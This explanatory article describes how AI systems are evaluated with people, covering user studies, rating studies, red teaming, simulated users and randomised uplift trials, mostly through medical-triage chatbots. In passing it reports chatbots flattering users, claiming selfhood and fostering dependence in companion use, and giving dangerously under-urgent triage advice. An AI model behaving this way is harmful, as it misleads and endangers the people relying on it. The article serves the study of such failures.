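# Evaluating AI systems with people: the design and reliability of user studies and red teaming

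## What user studies and red teaming measure

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means testing what it does and how well it does it. Much of this testing needs no people. A static benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of test items that a model answers, and often a program marks the answers too. Other evaluations need people because they measure what people do with the system, what they make of its answers, or what they can get out of it if they try. Most of the systems evaluated are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write text of their own, and the chatbots that companies build on them.

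Evaluations with people come in three designs. In a user study, people interact with the system under set conditions and researchers record the outcome. In a rating study, people score answers the system has already given. Red teaming is a structured attempt to make the system behave in undesirable ways to learn where it fails. Researchers don't always use the terms this way. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, describe their work as red teaming, but it is a rating study because physicians graded chatbots' answers to ordinary health questions and no one tried to make the chatbots misbehave.

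These methods are older than chatbots. Studies that randomly assign people to use an AI system or go without it follow the design of clinical trials, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws its rules from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Human-computer interaction research contributed the practices of watching people work with a machine and asking outside observers to judge the exchange. Red teaming began in military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that computer security adopted the term for skilled hackers who imitate an attacker and try to get into a particular network, and that AI testers took it from there. Testers still disagree about what it means to "break" a language model, whereas a network break-in is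 fairly easy to recognise.

### What a benchmark leaves out

The example throughout is a medical-advice chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which one in four American adults used AI tools for health advice. Suppose one of them is a 36-year-old man with asthma. He is wheezing, has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and asks the chatbot how soon he needs to be seen.

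A benchmark can establish whether a model knows the relevant medicine. But medical benchmarks rely heavily on exam questions, which include all the information needed to answer them. Draelos and colleagues reproduce a question from the American medical licensing exam that gives the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and examination findings, followed by a list of answers, one of which is correct. Beside it they print what people actually type into a search engine, such as "How do you fix numbness?" Responding to a query like this mostly involves working out what to ask next.

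*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three limits of static tests. Most of these tests stop after a single message and reply. They assume one "universal" user, although people differ in what they know and how they write. And they examine the output, not its effect on the person who reads it. The paper is mainly concerned with harms that build up over weeks, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, but the third limit also applies to a single question about asthma, because grading the answer cannot show whether the man goes to hospital.

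Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of self-triage, the decision whether and where to seek care. Language models on their own chose correctly in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and laypeople in 47.3% to 62.4%. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested whether advice from such tools improved the choices of 600 people in Germany. Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. With Ada, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, it barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%. Those who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice mostly moved towards more urgent care,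 and on cases that needed only self-care, the share of correct choices fell by half, from 16.3% to 8.1%.

These figures date from March 2024, and participants read a screen of advice that the researchers had obtained for them instead of chatting themselves. The trial also had no group that answered twice without advice. It is therefore poor evidence about today's chatbots, but good evidence that a tool's accuracy and its users' accuracy are separate quantities.

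### Three kinds of claim

Claims about a system divide into three kinds: that a behaviour can occur, how often it occurs, and what effects access to the system has. Each kind needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to support another.

One example is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 vignettes (short descriptions of a patient) and gave the tool 16 variants of each. One vignette described a man with asthma who, in the judgement of three physicians, belonged in the emergency department. When the message contained only his symptoms and history, 15 of 16 responses told him to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. Any one of those 15 would have been enough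 to show that the tool can under-triage an emergency, meaning that it can recommend less urgent care than the patient needs.

Red teaming mostly serves claims of this kind. CSET notes that it can prove a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there is none. If a team finds nothing, the system may be robust, or the team may have looked in the wrong places.

When a claim rests on one example, that example has to be sound. In August 2025, physicians published the case of a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide and went to an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* brought the case to a wide audience. The man said he got the idea from ChatGPT. The poisoning is certain, but BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide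 Toxicity* pointed out that the physicians could not verify what the chatbot wrote.

A claim about how often something happens needs a defined population of uses. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template in which one measures the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In the most widely quoted result of Ramaswamy and colleagues, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, the amount is a share, the concept is under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough), and the instances are 64 responses, 33 of which were under-triage. The 64 responses came from four vignettes that covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The researchers also ran four textbook emergencies,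 including stroke and anaphylaxis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the rate among emergencies that people bring to the tool, because the researchers chose the cases themselves and did not sample them from those emergencies.

Draelos and colleagues came closer to sampling a population of real questions. They put 222 questions, gathered from common internet searches, to four chatbots and had physicians judge the 888 answers. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The models date from late 2024, so these rates are out of date. Even then, the rates were specific to this list of questions, because the researchers kept only those that sought advice, which they considered the riskiest, and counted each question once however many people ask it. The results are a fair comparison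 of the four chatbots but are less useful for predicting how many bad answers patients receive in a week.

How a study defines what it measures can change a rate as much as the population it samples. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% across studies, and the lowest rate came from a study that counted only errors with a potential for harm.

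Records of real use solve the population problem because they cover a system's actual users, but self-selection can still obscure the system's effect. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers all 116,890 triage sessions that users completed on a public symptom-checking website over 28 weeks of 2025. Visitors chose between a fixed questionnaire and a conversational version built on a language model, and people who like to chat may differ from people who like forms. If the two groups then sought different care, researchers could not tell from the records whether the tool was the reason.

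Measuring the effect of access to an AI system requires a comparison group, preferably a randomly assigned one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, ran such an experiment over more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They randomly selected half of certain physicians' patients to get access to a chatbot before their appointment and gave the other half no access. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

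However, only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If the offer made no difference to those who ignored it, the whole effect came from the 17%, and the effect of use is 4.6 / 0.17, or about 27 percentage points fewer prescriptions. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate. A hospital that is thinking of offering the chatbot to everyone needs the 4.6-point effect. The 27-point effect applies to the kind of patient who takes up such an offer, and may not hold for the rest. Neither figure measures whether the patients were better off, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been ones they needed.

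The choice of comparison group also determines which effect a trial can measure. Tan and colleagues gave 802 American adults one of two kinds of chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's visit. Of those whose chatbot led them through a set sequence of steps, 73.8% felt prepared, against 57.0% of those with a plain chatbot. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial cannot show that using one is better than using none. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in China. Everyone consulted the chatbot, but one group first received short training videos. That group scored higher on awareness of its own health needs, 2.95 against 2.34, and the difference is the effect of the videos. The researchers had a good reason for not including a group that received ordinary care, since there were too few doctors to provide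 it.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which it supports the claim drawn from it. Social scientists have long split validity into four questions, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* restates them for trials of AI:

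- Construct validity: does the outcome capture the thing that the claim names?
- Internal validity: did access to the AI system produce the difference, or did something else?
- External validity: for which other people, tasks, settings and systems does the finding hold?
- Statistical conclusion validity: are the data strong enough to support the size and certainty of the claimed effect?

Construct validity causes the most trouble with chatbots because the concepts being measured are vague. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) describes the steps from a loose background concept to a precise definition, then to an instrument, and then to the measurements. Part of the concept can be lost at each step. "Good preparation for a doctor's visit", for example, can be measured in more than one way. Tan and colleagues had clinicians grade the conversations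 and asked the participants how prepared they felt. Both sets of ratings favoured the structured chatbot, but they did not correlate significantly with each other, so a study with only one of the two measures would have covered only part of what the phrase means.

A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still invalid. Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now). Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that this format contributed to the measured triage failures. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times with the forced letter and 25 times with a free answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department 0 times out of 25 by letter and 25 times out of 25 in its own words.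 The letter test was repeatable, but every time it gave the wrong picture of what the model would tell a patient in a free answer.

In a further experiment by the same team, models did worse with free text. On the 60 original vignettes, six models scored 81.8% with the original prompt and 78.7% when the message read like a patient's and the models answered in free text. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% in the original format and 50% in free text. All the free-text answers counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the judges had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no closer option. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate a change in what the models recommend from a change in how the scale records it. Their results do establish that a triage error rate means little unless the reader knows which answer format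 produced it.

### Model or system

A test may evaluate a model, which is the trained program itself, or a deployed system, which adds an interface, safeguards and a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model and the user does not see). In the trial by Tan and colleagues, both kinds of chatbot ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, inside the same app. Only the system prompts differed, and this difference produced a gap of almost 17 percentage points in the share of people who felt prepared.

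Safeguards can fail in ways that a test of the model alone would not reveal. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. After they added normal laboratory results to the same message, it appeared in none. A filter may also stop a bad answer before any user sees it. Testing the model alone would then overstate the danger to users, though it would correctly describe what the model can produce.

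Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. The models averaged 81.8%, close to the 80.0% that ChatGPT Health scored on the same vignettes in the original data, but the researchers cannot say how the product would have scored if it had been allowed to answer freely. CSET finds the same narrowness in red teaming. Most exercises test a single model in isolation, although an app may exchange data with a search engine or other services and fail where they connect.

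Testing the deployed system has its own drawback, because the developer can change it at any time. Draelos and colleagues collected the chatbots' answers by hand from their public websites, as a patient would. Partway through, Meta switched the model behind its site, so 15 of the 222 Llama answers came from version 3.0 and the other 207 from 3.1.

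## How the interaction is set up

The interaction protocol is the set of rules for an evaluation session with human participants. It covers the task, the instructions, the interface, the model's settings, the number of turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and the time allowed. Changing any of these can change the result, sometimes as much as changing the model does.

### The same questions with and without a person

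Two experiments put the same questions to a model alone and to people using that model. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) built conversations around 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects. The study recruited 650 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each person to either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot. For those nine, one group had to attempt each question unaided before opening the chat, and the other group went straight to the chat.

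The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times with no person involved. In the usual benchmark format, the model could reply only with the letter of an answer. In a second format, it replied freely and GPT-4o then picked out the model's final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column covers people who went straight to the chat.

| Subject | Model | Person alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | Person with model |
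|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Elementary maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
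| Physics | Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

In maths and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone, but clearly worse than GPT-4o answering alone in free text. The letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people with models by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text scores differed by 10, so about half of the benchmark's error came from the answer format. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chat.

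To find out where conversations failed, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times but that a person using it got wrong. There were over 300 such conversations. An obvious guess is that people ignored a correct answer, but GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% a wrong one. In 69% of these conversations the person's first real message was not a close restatement of the question, and it often left out something the problem needed. (GPT-4o also did the sorting, so these percentages depend on how well it read the transcripts.)

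People using a model also sometimes correctly answered questions that the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those conversations, the model itself had produced the right answer.

Participants could not copy and paste the question, which probably widened the gap. Chang and colleagues set this rule to imitate someone who has a question in their head and to stop people from pasting it into other tools. The rule suits a person wondering about a symptom, but a student with a homework sheet can paste the whole problem, so the free-text score may be the better forecast for that student. The study did not compare people who could paste with people who could not, so the size of this effect is unknown.

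The second experiment, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), concerned medical decisions. A team at the University of Oxford had three doctors write ten scenarios and agree on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which mostly meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected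 600 responses per group. They counted a participant's list of conditions as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' list.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

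In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the person supplied more later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

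The second loss occurred because people often left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. The average conversation contained 2.21 possible conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The scoring rule accounts for part of this loss, because an answer needed only one correct condition and a shorter list was less likely to include one.

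Differences in setup may explain why chatbots helped people in one experiment and not in the other. Chang and colleagues told participants working without the chatbot not to use outside tools, whereas the Oxford control group could use the internet. The maths and physics questions also came with four possible answers, while participants in the Oxford scenarios had to think of conditions themselves.

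Both experiments used models from 2024, so their scores are out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them will too. The gap between model and user also appears in biology, where studies have found models that outscore the novices they assist.

### Whose task it is and what people are told

In both experiments, the researchers assigned the task, so they knew the right answers and all participants faced the same problems. But nobody in the Oxford study was actually ill. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to keep participants safe, and they acknowledge that these leave out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because a frightened person may leave out important details, while someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that no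 written scenario covers.

In records of real chats, people chose their own tasks and meant what they asked, and the records are large enough to contain rare events. However, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies hold most of these records, and that the public collections come from self-selected users who may not be typical. The chats also often have no agreed right answer against which to grade the AI's responses.

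Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers designing tasks start with why people use a system and how they work with it. A person may hand over a whole job, ask for suggestions while doing the work themselves, write a report with the model, or just talk. Results from one use may not apply to another. In both experiments above, people were looking for an answer, so the results are weak evidence about people who use a system for company.

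Researchers also choose how to pay participants. Chang and colleagues paid five dollars plus ten cents for each correct answer, because a person with a real question would want to get it right. In their earlier pilot, accuracy was only about 3 points higher in the group with the bonus than in the group without it. Instructions can have a larger effect. In the Chinese trial by Li and colleagues, short training videos alone made people more aware of their own health needs. A study that trains its participants measures what trained users can do, so its results are too optimistic if the public gets no such training. In red teaming, instructions also determine what participants try to make the system do.

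### From one turn to several weeks

The main argument for testing whole conversations is that some harms can't be seen in a single reply. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two kinds. Compositional harms come from replies that look harmless individually but are harmful together. For example, a companion chatbot that tells a user every evening that it missed them may be a problem, even though saying so once is unremarkable. Emergent harms come from behaviour that appears only after several turns. Chatbots express selfhood and emotion, for example, more often later in a conversation than in the opening reply.

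On this account, a study in which people grade single replies is static even though people take part, while an automated test that follows a realistic conversation is interactive. Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to measure how the interaction affects the person, by surveying them or observing what they do next.

The usual objection to experiments with people is that they are expensive. One proposed answer is to use them first to establish that a behaviour has a certain effect, and then to run a cheap static test for the behaviour instead. This is sensible, but a link between behaviour and effect found in one group of users may not hold in another, so researchers have to keep checking it.

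*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models against nine rules for social behaviour, such as not flattering users and not claiming to have a human life. It first used 969 opening messages, about a third of them real messages sent to ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from real messages, and then 229 conversations of two to five turns. Models broke the rules more often in the longer conversations, but the comparison between models came out much the same. A one-turn test may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, while understating how often they break the rules.

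The size of the increase is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues chose the 229 conversations because ChatGPT's first reply had broken no rules and a later one had, so they are not typical. The users' messages also came from old conversations with ChatGPT, whereas a real person would have responded to what the new model wrote.

Other effects take longer than a conversation to appear. For example, a 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT studied chatbot use and loneliness over four weeks. A study that ends with the session can record how someone feels after a chat, but it cannot detect whether chatting is replacing time with friends, or whether a better mood has faded by the third week. Detecting these changes requires measuring the same people repeatedly.

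Running a study for longer does not by itself separate cause from effect. Researchers can randomly assign people a chatbot, but people largely decide how much to talk to it. If the heaviest users end a month-long study lonelier than the others, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. To find out which, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each person uses the chatbot and keep people to that amount for weeks. To measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, they would also need a group without one.

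Studies based on records of use have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nobody assigns the users to different conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. It covers far more people in their ordinary lives than a trial can. Long trials remain difficult to run, partly because most platforms for such studies support only single sessions.

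### The interface and the model behind it

Researchers often use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it text directly. The Oxford participants, for instance, typed into a research chat window that passed their messages to the models through an API. Most of the public instead uses a finished product such as the ChatGPT website.

Using a model through its chat interface instead of its API can change its scores even when no person is involved. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. They ran every prompt five times, turned off memory and web search where they could, and submitted each prompt to the API and the chat interface within seconds so that no update could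 happen in between. Scores were 3.4 points lower on average in the chat products. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

The average gap matters mainly because its size varied across models and tests. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in the chat product than through the API. Claude Sonnet 4.6 outscored the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same test through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but scored slightly below it in the chat product (88.3% to 89.0%). The products were also slightly less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the products, compared with 96.9% through the API.

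Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the products' behaviour with the settings that the API exposes. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing how long it reasons mattered in only one of eight tests. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly made the API about as inconsistent as the products, but barely changed the average size of the accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap and cover only five of the systems.)

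The cause remains unknown. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that the companies run slightly different models behind the two routes. Their prompts were benchmark questions with no live users, so it is also unclear how much the gap would matter in an ordinary conversation.

The same uncertainty applies to safeguards. Tests without safeguards measure what the model can produce, while tests with them measure what users get. Outside researchers who test a commercial product usually can't choose between the two, because filters, hidden instructions and other layers are built into the product together. Wang and colleagues could not remove one layer at a time, so they could not determine whether safeguards contributed to the gap. A study's results are much easier to interpret if it records the exact model version, access route, dates and active safeguards.

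### Models that play the user

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluations use a simulated user, a second model that plays the person. The simplest kind needs only a prompt. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment by telling GPT-4o that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, giving it a scenario and asking it to use everyday language. The simulated patient started a conversation with one of the three chatbots, software passed messages between them, and the simulated patient then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

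The simulated patients did much better than the people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. Simulated patients and people were also good at naming conditions in different scenarios.

Larger comparisons of human and simulated users have been done in customer service. The popular benchmark τ-bench tests AI agents, models that can look up and change records as well as talk, on requests from shoppers and airline passengers. A model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

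The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and quietly change approach when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15.3% of people's messages. Zhou and colleagues combined several such measures into a score out of 100 for resemblance to people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Four models specially trained to imitate people or users did no better. Agents succeeded less often with these models than with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' failure to follow the task.

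Simulated users are also poor judges of the service. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again, but it slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task. The benchmark's automatic scoring often disagreed with people too. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, so part of the disagreement over how well agents perform has nothing to do with who plays the customer.

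The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the same agent on the shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers then compared simulated customers with real people on 18 tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The first difference is probably exaggerated, because the researchers sorted tasks by five simulated runs. The agent may have failed all five runs of a task partly by chance, so its success rate could rise on a repeat even with the same simulator. Chance failures do not readily explain the fall from 60% to 39%, although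 each of these two groups contained only three tasks.

Simulators represent some people less accurately than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error across difficulty levels was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An evaluation with only simulated customers would not have shown the difference between the groups.

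Training simulated users on real conversations looks more promising than improving their prompts. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on what they had learned about real customers and tried it with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more realistic, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Chang and colleagues instead trained GPT-4o on the conversations from 60% of their questions and tested it on the rest. The correlation between simulated and real accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama.

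However, these gains look smaller when compared with a simpler method. The free-text test, which involves no simulated user, already had a correlation of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. For Llama, the trained simulator was barely better than asking the model the question directly. The simulator was also tested on new questions but with the same two chatbots and the same pool of people, so the result is weak evidence that it would predict how people fare with a new model, which is what an evaluator would most want from it.

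Simulated users remain useful for finding faults. If an agent deletes the wrong order while serving a simulated customer, the fault is real, even if the customer's behaviour is unnatural. Simulated users also let developers rerun the same conversations after each change to a system. Ibrahim and colleagues add that simulation can cover situations that would be unethical to test on people, such as a child or someone in a mental health crisis confiding in a chatbot. This is a strong reason to use simulation, but these are also the situations where simulated users are hardest to check against real people. Other research has found that simulators reduce marginalised groups to stereotypes.

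Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents by using simulated users on all tasks and people on a smaller set of easy and hard ones, then reporting whether both rank the agents in the same order. The check with people is essential because neither customer-service study had people try a range of agents, so neither shows that simulated customers would rank agents as real ones do.

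## Randomised comparisons of people with and without AI

Researchers use the term "uplift study" for a comparison of people with and without an AI system, although in some of these studies the AI makes people worse at the task. The most reliable kind is the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers decide at random who gets the AI.

### The steps of a trial

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a trial of management consultants that illustrates the steps. Researchers ran it with Boston Consulting Group in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. The results are dated, but trials still follow the same design.

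The researchers first decide who is eligible. In this study, 758 of the firm's consultants took part. Most had degrees from well-known universities, so the results may not hold for other workers.

Before the trial, researchers take a baseline measurement of each person. The consultants filled in a survey and did one task without AI. The baseline lets researchers adjust for each person's starting ability, which makes the later comparison more precise. They have to take it before assignment, because people who know they will get the AI may answer differently.

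The researchers then randomly assign each person to one of the trial's groups, called arms. In this trial, one arm worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Because the assignment is random, skilled and motivated people should be spread about evenly across the arms. If one arm then does better by more than luck would explain, the cause must be something the researchers gave only to that arm.

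In a small trial, chance can still put most of the experts in one arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends stratified assignment, in which researchers sort people into groups by expertise and experience with AI, then randomise within each group.

People can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect AI to do for them. Drug trials can use a dummy pill to keep patients from knowing which arm they are in. Trials of AI can still blind the people who assess the work. In one study, three graders scored each consultant's answers without knowing which arm the answers came from. This blinding is imperfect if graders recognise the style of AI-written text.

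Finally, the researchers compare the outcomes of everyone in each arm as randomly assigned, whether or not they followed instructions. Statisticians call this intention-to-treat analysis. Someone who never opened the chatbot still counts as part of the chatbot arm, because people who ignore a chatbot may be unusually confident or bored, and if the researchers drop them from one arm, the arms no longer match. The 4.6-point fall in prescriptions at the Chinese hospital was an intention-to-treat estimate.

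### How the task and the outcome can reverse the result

About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe. The others analysed a business case and recommended which of a company's brands to invest in. Using AI had opposite effects in the two groups.

| Task and outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (out of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
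| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: coherence (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business case: time taken (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and their work better. On the business case, it lowered the share of correct answers by an average of 19 percentage points. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the interview notes changed how it should be interpreted, and GPT-4 tended to miss this.

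The researchers designed it that way by testing both sets of tasks beforehand and adjusting them until GPT-4 could do the shoe tasks from simple prompts but could not do the business case without a lot of help. The trial therefore shows that AI can help with one task and harm performance on another that looks about as difficult. It can't show how often this happens in a consultant's week, since it included only one task on which AI harmed performance.

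The business case also shows that a trial's conclusion can depend heavily on which outcome it measures. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Consultants with GPT-4 scored higher, even among those whose recommendation was wrong. If the researchers had measured only coherence and speed, they would have concluded that GPT-4 helped with a task on which it led many people to the wrong answer. This is a good reason to name one primary outcome before the trial starts, and to choose the outcome that matters to whoever will act on the result.

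Training helped slightly with the shoe tasks but may have hurt performance on the business case, where the trained arm had the fewest correct answers. The gap between the two GPT-4 arms on that task was small and could be due to chance. Still, researchers who train participants to even out differences in skill should not assume that training always improves the results people get with an AI system.

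### Comparing people with themselves

The consultants' trial had a between-person design, in which each person works either with AI or without it. In a crossover design, each person does both, in random order.

A crossover trial needs fewer participants than a between-person trial because it removes differences between people from the comparison. If people's scores with and without AI have a correlation of r, a crossover trial needs (1 − r)/2 times as many participants for the same precision. When r is 0.5, that is a quarter as many.

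In a crossover design, however, what people learn in the first half carries over to the second. Someone who has watched a chatbot solve a problem may use the same approach later without it. That would raise their score without AI, so the trial would understate what the AI added. Researchers in a drug trial can wait for the drug to leave the body, but people don't reliably forget a useful approach during a break. Crossover designs therefore work better for tasks in which people have settled habits, such as programming by experts, than for tasks that are new to them.

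### METR's trial of software developers

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, used a design similar to the crossover design but randomised tasks instead of people. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the open-source projects in the study. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, with equal odds either way.

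The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one, so −50% would mean that AI halved the time.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who read a detailed description of the study, predicted reductions of 39% and 38% respectively. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Even after months of experience with both conditions, the developers were wrong by 39 percentage points.

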